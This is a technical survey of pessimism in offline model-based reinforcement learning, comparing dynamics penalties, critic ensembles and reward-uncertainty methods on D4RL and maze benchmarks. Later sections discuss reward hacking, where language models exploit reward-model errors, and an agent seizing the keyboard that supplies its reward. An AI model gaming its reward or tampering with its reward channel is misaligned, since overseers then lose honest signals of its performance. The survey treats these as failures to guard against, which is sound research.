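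*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* scores each dynamics model by the average squared gap between the critic's estimates and the Bellman targets under that model, and gives models with a smaller gap more weight. With a weighting strength of 1, two otherwise equal models with scores of 1 and 3 get weights of 88% and 12%. The notation labels the weights with the critic and the policy because a change in either can change which model scores best. If the critic is wrong, a model that shares its error can get the larger weight.

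A designer can reduce this circularity by also keeping a small penalty on the predicted states, or by using long rollouts, which replace much of the critic's estimate with predicted rewards.

### Shared representations

So far the critic and the dynamics model have been separate networks that both take the state as input. In agents such as Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC, an encoder compresses each observation into a code, which the dynamics, reward and value heads all take as input.

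Sharing makes value-based penalties more attractive in one way, because distances between codes have no fixed meaning. If training doubles every number in the code and halves the weights applied to it, the predictions stay the same but the ensemble's disagreement about the next code doubles. Separately trained encoders can even produce entirely different codes, which makes the distance between them meaningless. Values are always in units of reward, so the spread of targets stays meaningful in both cases.

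But sharing the encoder also makes the heads' errors less independent. Suppose the record never includes a gap in the floor, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent one. A landing point over a gap then gets the same code as one on solid ground. The dynamics head predicts that code, the reward head predicts a reward of 2, and the critic gives a value of 20. Several heads of each kind would probably agree, because they all receive the same incomplete code. Separate penalties for the three kinds of head would therefore all miss the gap.

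In MuZero and TD-MPC, the value loss also trains the encoder, so a penalty that lowers the value targets can change the encoder's output and, through it, the predicted rewards and next states. Dreamer stops the critic's gradients before they reach the encoder, so a value penalty there affects only the critic and the policy.

Park and Lee combined LEQ with DreamerV3 on eight datasets of camera images and scored 307.6 in total, while their version of MOPO on the same kind of model scored 203.3. This suggests that pessimism about values can work on a shared representation. However, LEQ also differs from MOPO in how it computes returns and updates the policy, and Park and Lee didn't compare shared with separate representations.

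## Why do penalties on dynamics fail when the model is accurate?

The penalties in MOPO and MOBILE and the halting rule in MOReL all depend on signs that the dynamics model may be wrong. As the model improves, these signs fade and the agent gets less protection. This is a problem if the agent faces dangers other than wrong predictions. Sims and colleagues tested for such dangers by giving the agent a perfect model.

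### The test with the true dynamics

They kept the base procedure, including short rollouts from recorded states, but replaced the learned model with the simulator that defines the task. Every imagined transition was then correct. Because the simulated robots move deterministically, the standard deviation in MOPO's penalty is zero, and so are MOReL's disagreement and the spread of MOBILE's targets. Inside the base procedure, all three methods then reduce to the same agent with no penalty, so one set of runs can represent them all. (In a random environment, an exact model would still predict some variance. MOPO's penalty would survive there, but it would penalise chance.)

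| Dataset | Learned model, MOBILE's penalty | True dynamics, penalty of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

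Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" without model errors. That describes five of the nine datasets, where the score fell by 84% to 95%. The drop on mixed hopper data was smaller and varied a lot between runs, and on two half-cheetah datasets almost nothing changed. (Those two have the same mean and the same standard deviation, so one entry may be a copying error.)

A second test, on medium-expert walker data, blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in different proportions. MOPO failed as the blend approached the truth, even with penalty weights of up to 200. But a more accurate model doesn't always hurt. *VIPO*'s training method cut the model's prediction error by almost a third, and the scores of both MOPO and MOBILE rose. Penalties fail when they become too small to serve whatever purpose they had besides correcting for model error.

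### How a state escapes correction

In the four-action example, a one-step rollout that drifts ends in the new state. The critic uses its value for that state in targets but never corrects it, because no transition starts there. If the value is too high, the policy drifts more often, so more of the later rollouts end in the new state, but still none start there.

An online agent would continue from the new state and learn that it is worth only 5. Here, every rollout stops one step too soon, so generating more of them doesn't help.

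With rollouts of k steps, a state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it at step k but no policy can reach it earlier. The published definition covers only steps 1 to k − 1, but it should also include step 0, because recorded states are starting points and receive updates. When the dynamics are random, "cannot reach" means that the probability of reaching the state is below some small threshold.

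An error of ε in the last state's value adds γε to the value one step earlier, γ²ε to the value one step before that, and so on. With γ = 0.9, if the critic values the new state at 20 instead of 5, the estimated value of drifting is 13.5 too high. So far this is a single error of limited size.

The value estimates can grow without limit because a neural critic uses the same weights for all states, so raising its value for drifting also changes its value for the new state. Suppose each rise of 1 in the value for drifting raises the new state's value by 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for drifting then rises by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Training the critic toward that target raises the next target by a further 1.17, and the increases keep getting larger. If the new state's value rose only as much as the value for drifting, each increase would be a tenth smaller than the last and the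 estimates would settle.

### Evidence for the mechanism

Sims and colleagues built a small environment to isolate the cause. A point moves on a plane, each action is added to its position, and the model of these dynamics is exact. Rollouts start in a square that runs from −2 to 2 along each axis and last 10 steps, whereas a full episode lasts 30.

The agent improved for about 25 rounds of training. Its policy then began heading for places it hadn't visited, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states. From then on, its values grew without limit. The final policy headed for an arbitrary spot at the edge, regardless of the rewards.

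They then repeated the training but supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states. This affected only 0.4% of the states used in training, and the agent learned the task. Since nothing else changed, this is strong evidence that incorrect values at those states caused the earlier failure in this environment. Supplying correct values isn't a practical remedy, because a designer doesn't know them.

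The evidence from D4RL is less direct. With a learned model and no penalty, the critic's values on medium-expert walker data passed 10¹⁰. At a discount factor of 0.99, values that large would require rewards of around 10⁸ per step, because a constant reward adds up to 100 times its size. The average rewards in the rollouts were far smaller, and no higher than the true rewards.

| Dataset | Reward per step in the model | True reward per step |
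|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

This rules out model exploitation as the source of the explosion, because no value can exceed the highest reward divided by 1 − γ, even under a model that sends the agent to entirely the wrong states. The agent can still exploit the model within that limit. The false value of leaping is 18, well below the limit, and an agent that believes it earns no reward.

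Other problems can also hold back an agent that has a perfect model. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) gave online MBPO an exact model with one-step rollouts on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots. On four of the six, it didn't consistently learn faster than SAC, which uses no model. Edge-of-reach states should be less of a problem for an online agent, because it can visit the states where its rollouts end and later start rollouts from them. With a learned model, the critic often greatly underestimated values. Stabilising the critic's outputs and periodically resetting the policy and critic networks each helped a little, but neither made MBPO match SAC across the tasks.

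### Taking the minimum of many critics

Sims and colleagues' remedy is called reach-aware value learning, or RAVL. It puts no penalty on the dynamics and changes the Bellman target to

r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′),

where the minimum runs over N critics. They used ten critics on eleven D4RL datasets and thirty on the other. The critics learn similar values where training corrects them and tend to differ where it doesn't. In the environment with the moving point, their disagreement was much higher at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere.

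In the running example, the minimum lowers the estimate for drifting from as much as 18 to 3.6, close to the true 4.5, and the agent stays.

Standard SAC already takes the smaller of two critics' values, yet it collapsed with the true dynamics. Two critics are often too few. Suppose that critics' values for an unfamiliar state follow a bell curve with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 8, and that drifting there looks better than staying if the smallest value is above 11.1. This happens 30% of the time with two independent critics and 0.2% of the time with ten. If the policy can search among 100 such states, at least one state will almost certainly look better than staying when there are two critics, while the chance is about 20% when there are ten.

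These figures assume that the critics err independently. To make the critics differ more, RAVL adds a diversity term with weight η to their loss. The term comes from EDAC, a model-free method that also takes the minimum over many critics. The computer can evaluate critics in parallel, so going from 2 to 100 lengthened training by only about 1%.

With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 on the nine datasets in the first table, compared with 38.5 for the agent with no penalty. With a learned model, RAVL averaged 93.8. But Sims and colleagues retuned η for the runs with the true dynamics, raising it from 1 to 200 on medium-expert walker data, so they haven't shown that a designer could improve the model without changing RAVL's settings. η can matter with a learned model too. On mixed half-cheetah data, scores ranged from 61.7 to 74.9 as η varied between 1 and 100.

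RAVL's success on D4RL is also less specific evidence about the cause of the collapse than the test with corrected values. Taking the minimum over ten critics lowers every value on which they disagree, so it would help against overestimation from other sources too.

### The same minimum without a model

EDAC uses the same minimum as RAVL but restricts the agent much more. Bootstrapping is safe if the pair (s′, a′) in the target resembles pairs the critic trains on, or if the episode ends at s′, so no later value is needed.

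A model-free agent trains its critics only on recorded state-action pairs. Where the new policy departs from the recorded behaviour, the critics give different estimates for its action, and using the minimum lowers the action's value. This encourages the agent to stay close to the recorded behaviour in every state.

A model-based agent trains its critics on rollouts of its current policy. The training data therefore covers the action a′ wherever it covers the state, and the critics disagree mainly at edge-of-reach states. In the table, "low" means the lowest estimate among critics that have never trained on the action.

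| Action | Minimum without a model | Minimum with rollouts | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leap, if the model is right | low | 18 | 18 |
| Leap, if the model is wrong | low | 18 | 0 |
| Press, repeatedly | low | 20 | 0 |
| Drift | low | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The extra freedom is useful only when the model is accurate. RAVL takes the leap that EDAC would avoid, whether or not it works. With the false reward in place, RAVL keeps pursuing it because its critics agree on the false values.

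On D4RL, the freedom helped mostly on the half-cheetah, where RAVL scored 78.7 on medium data and 74.9 on mixed data, compared with EDAC's 65.9 and 61.3. On the eight hopper and walker datasets, RAVL averaged 79.6 and EDAC 81.2. Over all twelve datasets, RAVL averaged 77.3, EDAC 76.0 and MOBILE 80.0.

### Did earlier penalties work by accident?

Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties on dynamics succeeded on D4RL mainly because they happened to discourage edge-of-reach states. These states tend to lie far from the data, where the model is less certain, so a penalty meant to address model errors would partly discourage them too.

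Their direct evidence is a correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics. It was 0.49 on mixed hopper data, 0.43 on medium-expert walker data and 0.27 on medium half-cheetah data, so the two signals share only 7% to 24% of their variation. The correlation also can't show which of the two problems the penalty solved, because both signals would rise with distance from the data either way.

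RAVL's scores support the conclusion better. When the agent had many critics, replacing the learned model with a perfect one raised its average score by only 2.2 points. Model errors therefore seem to have lowered scores only slightly on these nine datasets, at least for an agent with rollouts of one or five steps.

Other results are evidence against this explanation. MOReL's long imagined trajectories leave little room for edge-of-reach errors, yet without halting, its planner still eventually did badly on three robots, most likely because of false predictions. Park and Lee's models all let a robot walk through the walls of a maze, an error that no number of critics would have revealed. The agent also doesn't always collapse without a penalty. When Rigter and colleagues switched off RAMBO's adversarial updates, the walker still averaged 58.6 with five-step rollouts, so implementation details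 probably matter too.

Sims and colleagues limit the claim to benchmarks like D4RL, where learned models are already very accurate. They treat dynamics error as a separate problem and suggest combining RAVL with a dynamics penalty where that error is serious.

They did this for agents that learn from camera images, adding five critics to an offline version of Dreamer, which imagines five steps ahead in a learned representation. They kept Dreamer's disagreement penalty because removing it lowered the scores. The average over eight datasets rose from 35.5 to 37.6, a small gain given the spread between runs. Scores rose on all four medium and medium-expert datasets and fell on both mixed ones. That fits the theory, since narrow data should leave more states out of reach, but these results can't show that critics alone are enough, because the penalty was still in place.

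### Are COMBO and RAMBO exposed too?

Sims and colleagues write that COMBO and RAMBO also fail as models become more accurate, but they didn't test either method with the true dynamics. Neither method uses an uncertainty estimate, so the argument that the penalty shrinks to zero doesn't apply directly to them.

COMBO's penalty doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right. With equal shares of real and imagined data, it still subtracts 2β from the value of drifting when the model is perfect. (Sims and colleagues describe COMBO as penalising pairs outside the rollouts, but it penalises pairs that are more common in the rollouts than in the data.)

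But COMBO applies this penalty to the action of drifting. It doesn't lower the value of the new state, because no imagined transition begins there. If feedback in the critic keeps raising that value, a fixed penalty of 2β will eventually be too small. COMBO's guarantee doesn't help, because it assumes imagined trajectories of unlimited length. COMBO is probably better protected than MOPO here, but it can still fail.

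How RAMBO behaves with an accurate model depends on how the designer obtains that model. If a fixed simulator replaces the learned model, RAMBO has nothing to retrain and becomes the base procedure with no protection. If the model is learned but very accurate, the adversarial updates continue, and they lower the probability of outcomes that the critic rates highly, including overvalued edge-of-reach states.

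The recorded data would do little to prevent such a change. If the data consist of complete trajectories, each transition leads to another recorded state or ends the episode. The data therefore contain no transitions into edge-of-reach states, so RAMBO can alter the model's predictions of those transitions. The agent would then avoid drifting because RAMBO had replaced a correct prediction with a false one.

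### Longer rollouts

A designer can also reduce the error by moving the end of the rollout further away. Ni and colleagues extended the error analysis to policies with a memory. They show that after H steps of backward updates along a rollout, the error in the first value is at most

Σ γʲδⱼ + γᴴε.

Here ε is the error at the last state and the δⱼ are the critic's fitting errors along the way. Suppose the critic overvalues the last state by 15 wherever the rollout ends and fits everything else perfectly. With γ = 0.9, drifting looks worth 18 with one-step rollouts and 9.7 with ten-step rollouts, so ten steps are enough to make the agent stay.

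The scores of Ni and colleagues' agent, which has no penalty, fit this account. It averaged 80.1 on the twelve D4RL datasets when rollouts stopped only if disagreement exceeded the highest value found in the data. Lowering the limit to the 90th percentile made rollouts much shorter, and the average fell to 22.5. These runs used learned models, so the problem isn't limited to perfect ones.

The bound measures error relative to the policy's value in the model, so it leaves out the model's own errors, which accumulate over a long rollout. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) explains that shorter rollouts limit these errors but require the agent to bootstrap many times to carry a reward back over a long task, which causes biases to build up.

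A model built for long predictions eases the dilemma. *ADM-V2* (Lin et al., 2026) runs imagined episodes to their full length, up to 1,000 steps, and reports the best results so far on D4RL and on NeoRL, a similar benchmark with narrower data. Other dynamics models got worse over rollouts of that length. The method still subtracts an uncertainty penalty, and as Ni and colleagues point out, its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong. With a light penalty, very long rollouts could lower the score.

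Ni and colleagues' own agent also sometimes needed a penalty. On medium hopper data, it scored 54.2 without one, despite its long rollouts, and 105.8 with a penalty for disagreement between the models.

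## What protects the agent when its learned reward is wrong?

An agent with perfect dynamics and accurate critics can still press forever in the four-action example, because the false reward of 2 comes from the reward head. Most of the methods so far were designed to protect against wrong dynamics. This is reasonable for simulated robots, since a designer can compute the reward from the robot's speed and effort. But nobody has such a formula for how much better a patient feels, so the agent has to learn that reward from recorded ratings.

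### Reward errors in MOPO and MOReL

MOPO's derivation compares two MDPs that share their rewards. If the agent also learns the reward, the difference between imagined and real returns gains a second term at every step:

η̂(π) − η(π) = E[Σ γᵗ(r̂(s_t, a_t) − r(s_t, a_t) + γG(s_t, a_t))].

When the agent presses, G is zero and the learned reward is 2 too high each time. Discounted at 0.9, these errors add up to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, which is the whole overestimate.

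In a footnote, Yu and colleagues extend the theory by treating the reward as part of the next state, so u must bound the error in both together. In the example, a reward plus the discounted value of the next state lies between 0 and 20, so the weight on u becomes 20. The model always predicts a reward of 2 for pressing and the real reward is always 0, so u is 1. The penalty for each press is then 20, and the estimate for pressing forever falls to −180. The agent rejects pressing, but the penalty is ten times too large because it also allows for a wrong next state. With separate penalties of 2 for a wrong reward and 18 for a wrong next state, only the first would apply, and the estimate would be 0.

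MOPO's code gives the agent some protection against a wrong learned reward, because its uncertainty estimate u includes each network's standard deviation for the reward as well as for the next state. For a robot with eleven state components, each network outputs twelve standard deviations, one per component and one for the reward. If all twelve are 0.1, u is 0.35. If only the reward's standard deviation rises to 1, u rises to 1.05. But u stays small when the networks predict different rewards, each with a small standard deviation.

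MOReL's detector measures disagreement only between predicted next states. If its four models all predict that pressing leads back to the start, the action counts as known, however much their reward predictions differ. Kidambi and colleagues mention that the agent can learn an unknown reward from the data, but their bound has no term for errors in the learned reward. If that reward is off by at most ε at every known state-action pair, each side of the bound needs an extra ε/(1 − γ). In the example, this extra term is 1 when ε is 0.1.

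A designer could add the predicted reward to the numbers the detector compares. If the detector then flags pressing, the agent collects the predicted reward of 2 once and halts, so pressing is worth 2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −16. A single threshold for all these numbers would mix metres with units of reward, so a separate threshold for the reward is probably easier to set.

### Penalising disagreement between reward heads

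A more direct remedy is to train several reward heads and subtract a multiple of their standard deviation from their average prediction. Suppose five heads predict 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 for pressing. Their average is 1.4 and their standard deviation is 0.8. The table gives the resulting estimates for pressing forever.

| Case | Average of heads | Average minus standard deviation | Lowest head | True value |
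|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads disagree, pressing pays 0 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads disagree, pressing pays 1.4 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| All heads predict 2, pressing pays 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Staying is worth 10. If the agent averages the heads' predictions, it still presses, but a penalty weight just over 0.5 makes it stay. If the true reward for pressing is 1.4, that penalty leaves the agent with 4 less reward than it would get by pressing. When all five heads predict 2, they don't disagree, so neither applying the penalty nor using the lowest prediction changes what the agent does.

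The weight can be much smaller than MOPO's, because a single wrong reward can reduce the return by at most 2, while a single wrong next state can reduce it by 18. A false reward does most of its harm when the agent collects it repeatedly, and the penalty applies each time. MOBILE's penalty on the spread of Bellman targets would also reflect disagreement among these heads, provided each target uses a different head's reward.

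### Missing labels and false labels

Whether the heads disagree depends on why the reward is wrong. In the example, the record contains no reward for pressing, so the heads have to extrapolate and may do so differently. A worst-case reward, such as RAMBO's, can help here even if they all extrapolate to 2.

Now suppose the record contains a thousand presses, and a faulty sensor logged a reward of 2 for each. Every head learns to predict 2, and more data from the same sensor only reduces their uncertainty. RAMBO has to fit the false labels too, and COMBO no longer penalises pressing because it is common in the data.

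Random mistakes are less dangerous. If the sensor wrongly logs 2 for a tenth of the presses and 0 for the rest, a well-trained head predicts about 0.2. Pressing forever then looks worth 2, so the agent stays. But with only three recorded presses, all three labels could be wrong, and disagreement between heads trained on different resamples wouldn't reveal the errors.

Penalties on reward uncertainty don't protect the agent from reward labels that are wrong in the same way everywhere. The agent may still behave well if its pessimism keeps it close to the data and the data show good behaviour.

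### Agents trained on deliberately wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this happens surprisingly often. They replaced the recorded rewards with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents, including some with the correct rewards, using five model-free offline algorithms, and scored the policies on the true reward. The table gives D4RL scores for ATAC, an algorithm proven to be pessimistic.

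| Dataset | Copying the data | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, mixed | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, mixed | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

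On medium hopper data, all three wrong rewards led to higher scores than the true one. The hopper's true reward encourages staying upright and moving forward, so the negated reward punishes both. Yet the agent trained on the negated reward stayed up for 998 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 in the recorded episodes.

Li and colleagues explain this by proving that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximises the recorded reward, whether or not that reward is correct, among policies that stay within the data in the long run. An episode ends when the hopper falls, so trajectories that lead to a fall soon run out of data. To stay within the data for a thousand steps, the hopper has to keep its balance. The "survival instinct" in the paper's title is this incentive to avoid running out of data.

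Copying the recorded actions doesn't protect the agent in the same way. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a key and avoid lava. Recorded trajectories ended early if they touched the lava, while an agent at the key could stay there forever. Pessimistic value iteration, Jin and colleagues' algorithm, reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards. The agent that copied recorded actions failed because an action that is common in the data can still lead to a place where the data end.

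The four-action example shows the same effect under MOReL. If every recorded reward were 0, staying would be worth 0 and a flagged leap would be worth −18. If the rewards were negated, staying would be worth −10 and a flagged leap −18. The agent would stay in both cases, but a false reward for pressing would still mislead it. Li and colleagues extended their proof to MOReL and MOPO but did not train any model-based agents.

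Two choices in the experiments gave the agents some information about the true task. Li and colleagues tuned the amount of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, using scores on the true reward. For the hopper and walker, they also removed the transitions in which the robot falls, since an agent could otherwise stay within the data by falling. They checked the effect of this by training ATAC with the true reward on the data without falls. The score hardly changed on medium hopper data, but it rose from 5.6 to 18.8 on random hopper data. The removal therefore accounts for most of the apparent benefit of wrong rewards on the random data, where the agent trained with zero reward scored 22.6.

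The effect disappears when survival doesn't distinguish good behaviour from bad. Half-cheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so a slow run keeps the agent within the data as well as a fast one does. On the medium-expert data, wrong rewards roughly halved ATAC's score, leaving it well below the score from copying. Mixed data also offer many ways to survive, and wrong rewards lowered the hopper and walker scores on those data by between 18 and 53 points. Mixed data otherwise suit model-based agents, but a designer who doubts the reward labels has reason to prefer narrower data that show only good behaviour.

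Protection also depends on the algorithm. On medium walker data, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward but only 1.2 to 14.5 with the wrong ones. COMBO extends CQL, so assuming that it is robust to wrong rewards would be risky.

Li and colleagues also tested whether safe data are enough to produce a safe agent. They removed every transition that incurred a safety cost from sixteen datasets and trained ATAC on the rest. It stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised method for each task did so on seven. But on four tasks that involve moving in circles, ATAC's cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit.

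Staying near the data can also preserve bad behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that if the data contain a racial or gender bias, relabelling the rewards can't easily remove it.

### Pessimism about whole world-models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the theoretical case for including rewards in the worst case. Each of the agent's world-models predicts both observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The agent assigns a probability to each model and updates it by Bayes' rule. It collects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models.

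A model in which pressing gives a reward of 2 fits the record as well as one in which it gives 0. If both are in the set, the worst-case return for pressing is 0, so the agent stays. The set contains every model with enough probability, so this protection doesn't depend on a few trained networks happening to disagree.

The value of β determines how cautious the agent is. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the model in which leaping reaches the good state, and 0.08 to a model in which leaping leads to a worthless state. With β = 0.85, the set contains only the first model, so the agent leaps. With β = 0.95, the set contains both, so the agent stays.

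Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is about events that have never happened. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause such an event is at most

(1 − β)/(c w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world-model. For the proof, they construct a second model that matches the true one until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Its initial probability is c times w. Until the event happens, both models make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio between them. If β is high enough to keep the second model in the set, any policy that causes the event now has a worst-case return of zero. The designer doesn't need to describe the event, but the model class has to contain this second model as well as the true one.

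The drawback is that β must be extreme. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.999999. An agent that cautious also keeps many models in which a harmless new action ends in disaster, so it mostly avoids new actions.

To limit this inaction, Cohen and Hutter give the agent a mentor, such as a person, who can act in its place. At each step the agent samples a world-model and a guess at the mentor's policy, and uses them to estimate the mentor's return. It hands over control if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case return is zero. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses with equal probability between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to choose the better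 one more than half the time.

An offline agent has no mentor to ask, so it can't acquire new behaviour this way. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that their agent can be computed in practice only for very simple model classes, and that their performance results hold only in the limit.

They suggest, informally, that such pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its own reward. If an operator types the rewards on a keyboard, the agent could model the reward as whatever number someone types or as the operator's satisfaction. Both models fit the record as long as nobody has tampered with the keyboard. Seizing the keyboard increases the reward only under the first model, so a pessimistic agent would leave it alone. But the agent still treats the rewards it has observed as real. If the operator has mistakenly typed 2 after every press, models that predict 0 lose their probability,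 and the agent presses.

### Ensembles of reward models for language models

The best-tested practical case comes from language models, where the dynamics are known exactly. The next state is the text so far plus the next piece of text, so the learned reward can be tested without interference from errors in a dynamics model. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with a high predicted reward.

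This training can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model exploits the reward model's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem as decision-making with a misspecified model, and notes that it can arise even when the reward model fits the recorded preferences well. The language model then typically produces repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that people rate poorly.

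*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of several finished answers. Optimising against a single reward model could fail to improve the score from another reward model trained on the same preferences. Ensembles reduced this problem, which is the reward equivalent of networks extrapolating differently. They worked better when their members started general pretraining from different random weights than when the members differed only in their later training on preferences.

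Some forms of reward hacking survived even in the more varied ensembles, because all the members made similar errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, likewise reports that combining the members conservatively greatly reduced the harm from over-optimising the reward, particularly when the preference labels were noisy, but didn't remove failures that every member shared.

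*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when a language model is trained on an ensemble of n reward models that are right on average, its expected true reward approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, training converges to the policy that is best for the biased reward. Suppose each model's score for an answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2, plus a shared error of 1. Averaging 16 models reduces the independent part to 0.5, and averaging 400 reduces it to 0.1. The shared error remains 1 in both cases, and penalizing disagreement between the models doesn't remove it either.

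Attaching several reward heads to one shared network reduces the compute an ensemble needs. But *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which such heads protected less well against reward hacking than ensembles whose members each had their own LoRA adapter, a small set of trained adjustments to the network. The same concern applies to an agent whose reward heads share one encoder.

A penalty can also come from a single reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers a reward that is a weighted sum of an answer's features h. Let Σ be the covariance of these features at the fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning, and suppose the true weights may differ from the learned ones by any Δ with ΔᵀΣΔ ≤ B. The lowest reward consistent with this is then

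r̂ − √B √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h).

The worst-case reward is therefore the predicted reward minus an uncertainty penalty. If B is 1 and two features have variances of 1 and 0.01, an answer loses 1 unit of reward for a value of 1 on the first feature alone and 10 units for the same value on the second alone. The method also adds a reference point to the penalty, so that it better reflects how far an answer's features differ from the usual ones.

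Penalizing answers that are rare in the fine-tuning data discourages strange answers that score well, but not familiar ones that people overrate. If raters have always preferred confident wording to correct content, confident answers will be common in that data and get only a small penalty. An ensemble of reward models trained on the same ratings would also score them highly, with little disagreement.

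## How do the options compare in tests, and is pessimism needed at all?

Researchers have published scores for all five placements of pessimism on D4RL's simulated running and hopping tasks. The table averages each method's scores over the three robots. Later papers mostly use v2 of D4RL's datasets, which contains more skilled behaviour than the original v0.

| Method | Where pessimism enters | Random | Medium | Mixed | Medium-expert | All twelve | Source and version |
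|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | reward | 25.9 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 95.1 | 70.3 | rerun by Sun and colleagues, v2 |
| MOReL | continuation | 38.8 | 71.8 | 61.2 | 85.9 | 64.4 | RAMBO's comparison, listed as v2 |
| COMBO | critic's loss | 21.2 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 101.5 | 66.8 | own paper, version unclear |
| RAMBO | model | 24.4 | 85.8 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 68.9 | own paper, v2 |
| MOBILE | target | 29.7 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 112.0 | 80.0 | own paper, v2 |
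| LEQ | target | 28.2 | 83.3 | 89.4 | 106.8 | 76.9 | Park and Lee, v2 |
| RAVL | target | 27.6 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 109.2 | 77.3 | own paper, v2 |

The three methods that lower the Bellman target have the highest averages. They are also the three newest, so their designers could start from better code and settings.

### Why the ranking is weak evidence about placement

MOPO scored 28.0 on medium hopper data in its own paper, which used the v0 datasets. On v2, it scored 48.0 in RAMBO's comparison and 62.8 in a later rerun by Sun and colleagues, a difference that a change of data can't explain. On medium walker data, the same two sources report −0.2 and 84.1, and MOPO's averages over all twelve datasets are about 34 and 70. Park and Lee describe the rerun as an improved version of MOPO. The average doubled with the penalty still on the reward, whereas the best and worst methods in the table are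 only 16 points apart.

Some published figures are also mislabelled or miscopied. RAMBO's comparison labels the scores from COMBO's own paper as v0 and lists a separate set of v2 scores. But eight of the twelve scores are identical in both sets, which is hardly possible with different data. Ni and colleagues swap RAMBO's scores on medium and mixed data. In Park and Lee's table, several scores on two datasets are shifted by one column, so MOPO's 103.5 on mixed hopper data appears as COMBO's score, which should be 89.5.

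Designers usually choose hyperparameters by testing them in the real environment, and the number of trials differs between methods. RAMBO's scores are the best of three configurations per dataset, while Ni and colleagues tune two hyperparameters per dataset over wide ranges and report the best result. Scores can also vary more between runs of one method than between methods. For example, LEQ's score of 74.9 on medium walker data has a standard deviation of 26.9.

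The methods differ in rollout length as well as in their penalties. MOPO's rollouts last one or five steps, LEQ's ten, and MOReL's up to 500. Longer rollouts reduce the error behind "drift" in the four-action example regardless of the penalty, so a difference in scores between two of these methods can't be attributed to where they apply pessimism.

### Mazes

In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze and is rewarded only when it reaches the goal. The table sums success rates in per cent. IQL (implicit Q-learning) is a model-free method that never uses its critic to evaluate unrecorded actions. TAP learns to predict whole recorded trajectories and searches among them for a good plan.

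| Method | Two small mazes (of 200) | Four medium and large mazes (of 400) | Two extra-large mazes (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | 120.0 | 0 | – |
| CQL | 158.0 | 145.6 | – |
| IQL | 149.7 | 228.3 | 23.9 |
| TAP | 150.0 | 319.0 | 48.0 |
| MOPO | 0 | 0 | – |
| MOReL | 0 | 0 | – |
| COMBO | 137.6 | 0 | – |
| RAMBO | 25.0 | 42.0 | – |
| MOBILE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LEQ | 165.4 | 223.8 | 81.6 |

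The scores for MOPO and MOReL come from RAMBO's comparison, where both failed in every maze. Model-free methods did far better, and COMBO, which most resembles CQL, succeeded only in the small mazes. The model-based agents probably failed because they planned routes through walls, as LEQ's agent sometimes did.

LEQ caught up with the best model-free method, but its lead is smaller than Park and Lee report. They give IQL's total for the first six mazes as 354.1, but their entries for IQL add up to 378.0. LEQ's total is 388.8, so it leads by 11 points instead of 35. LEQ has a clear advantage in the extra-large mazes, but TAP beats it by a wide margin in the medium and large ones.

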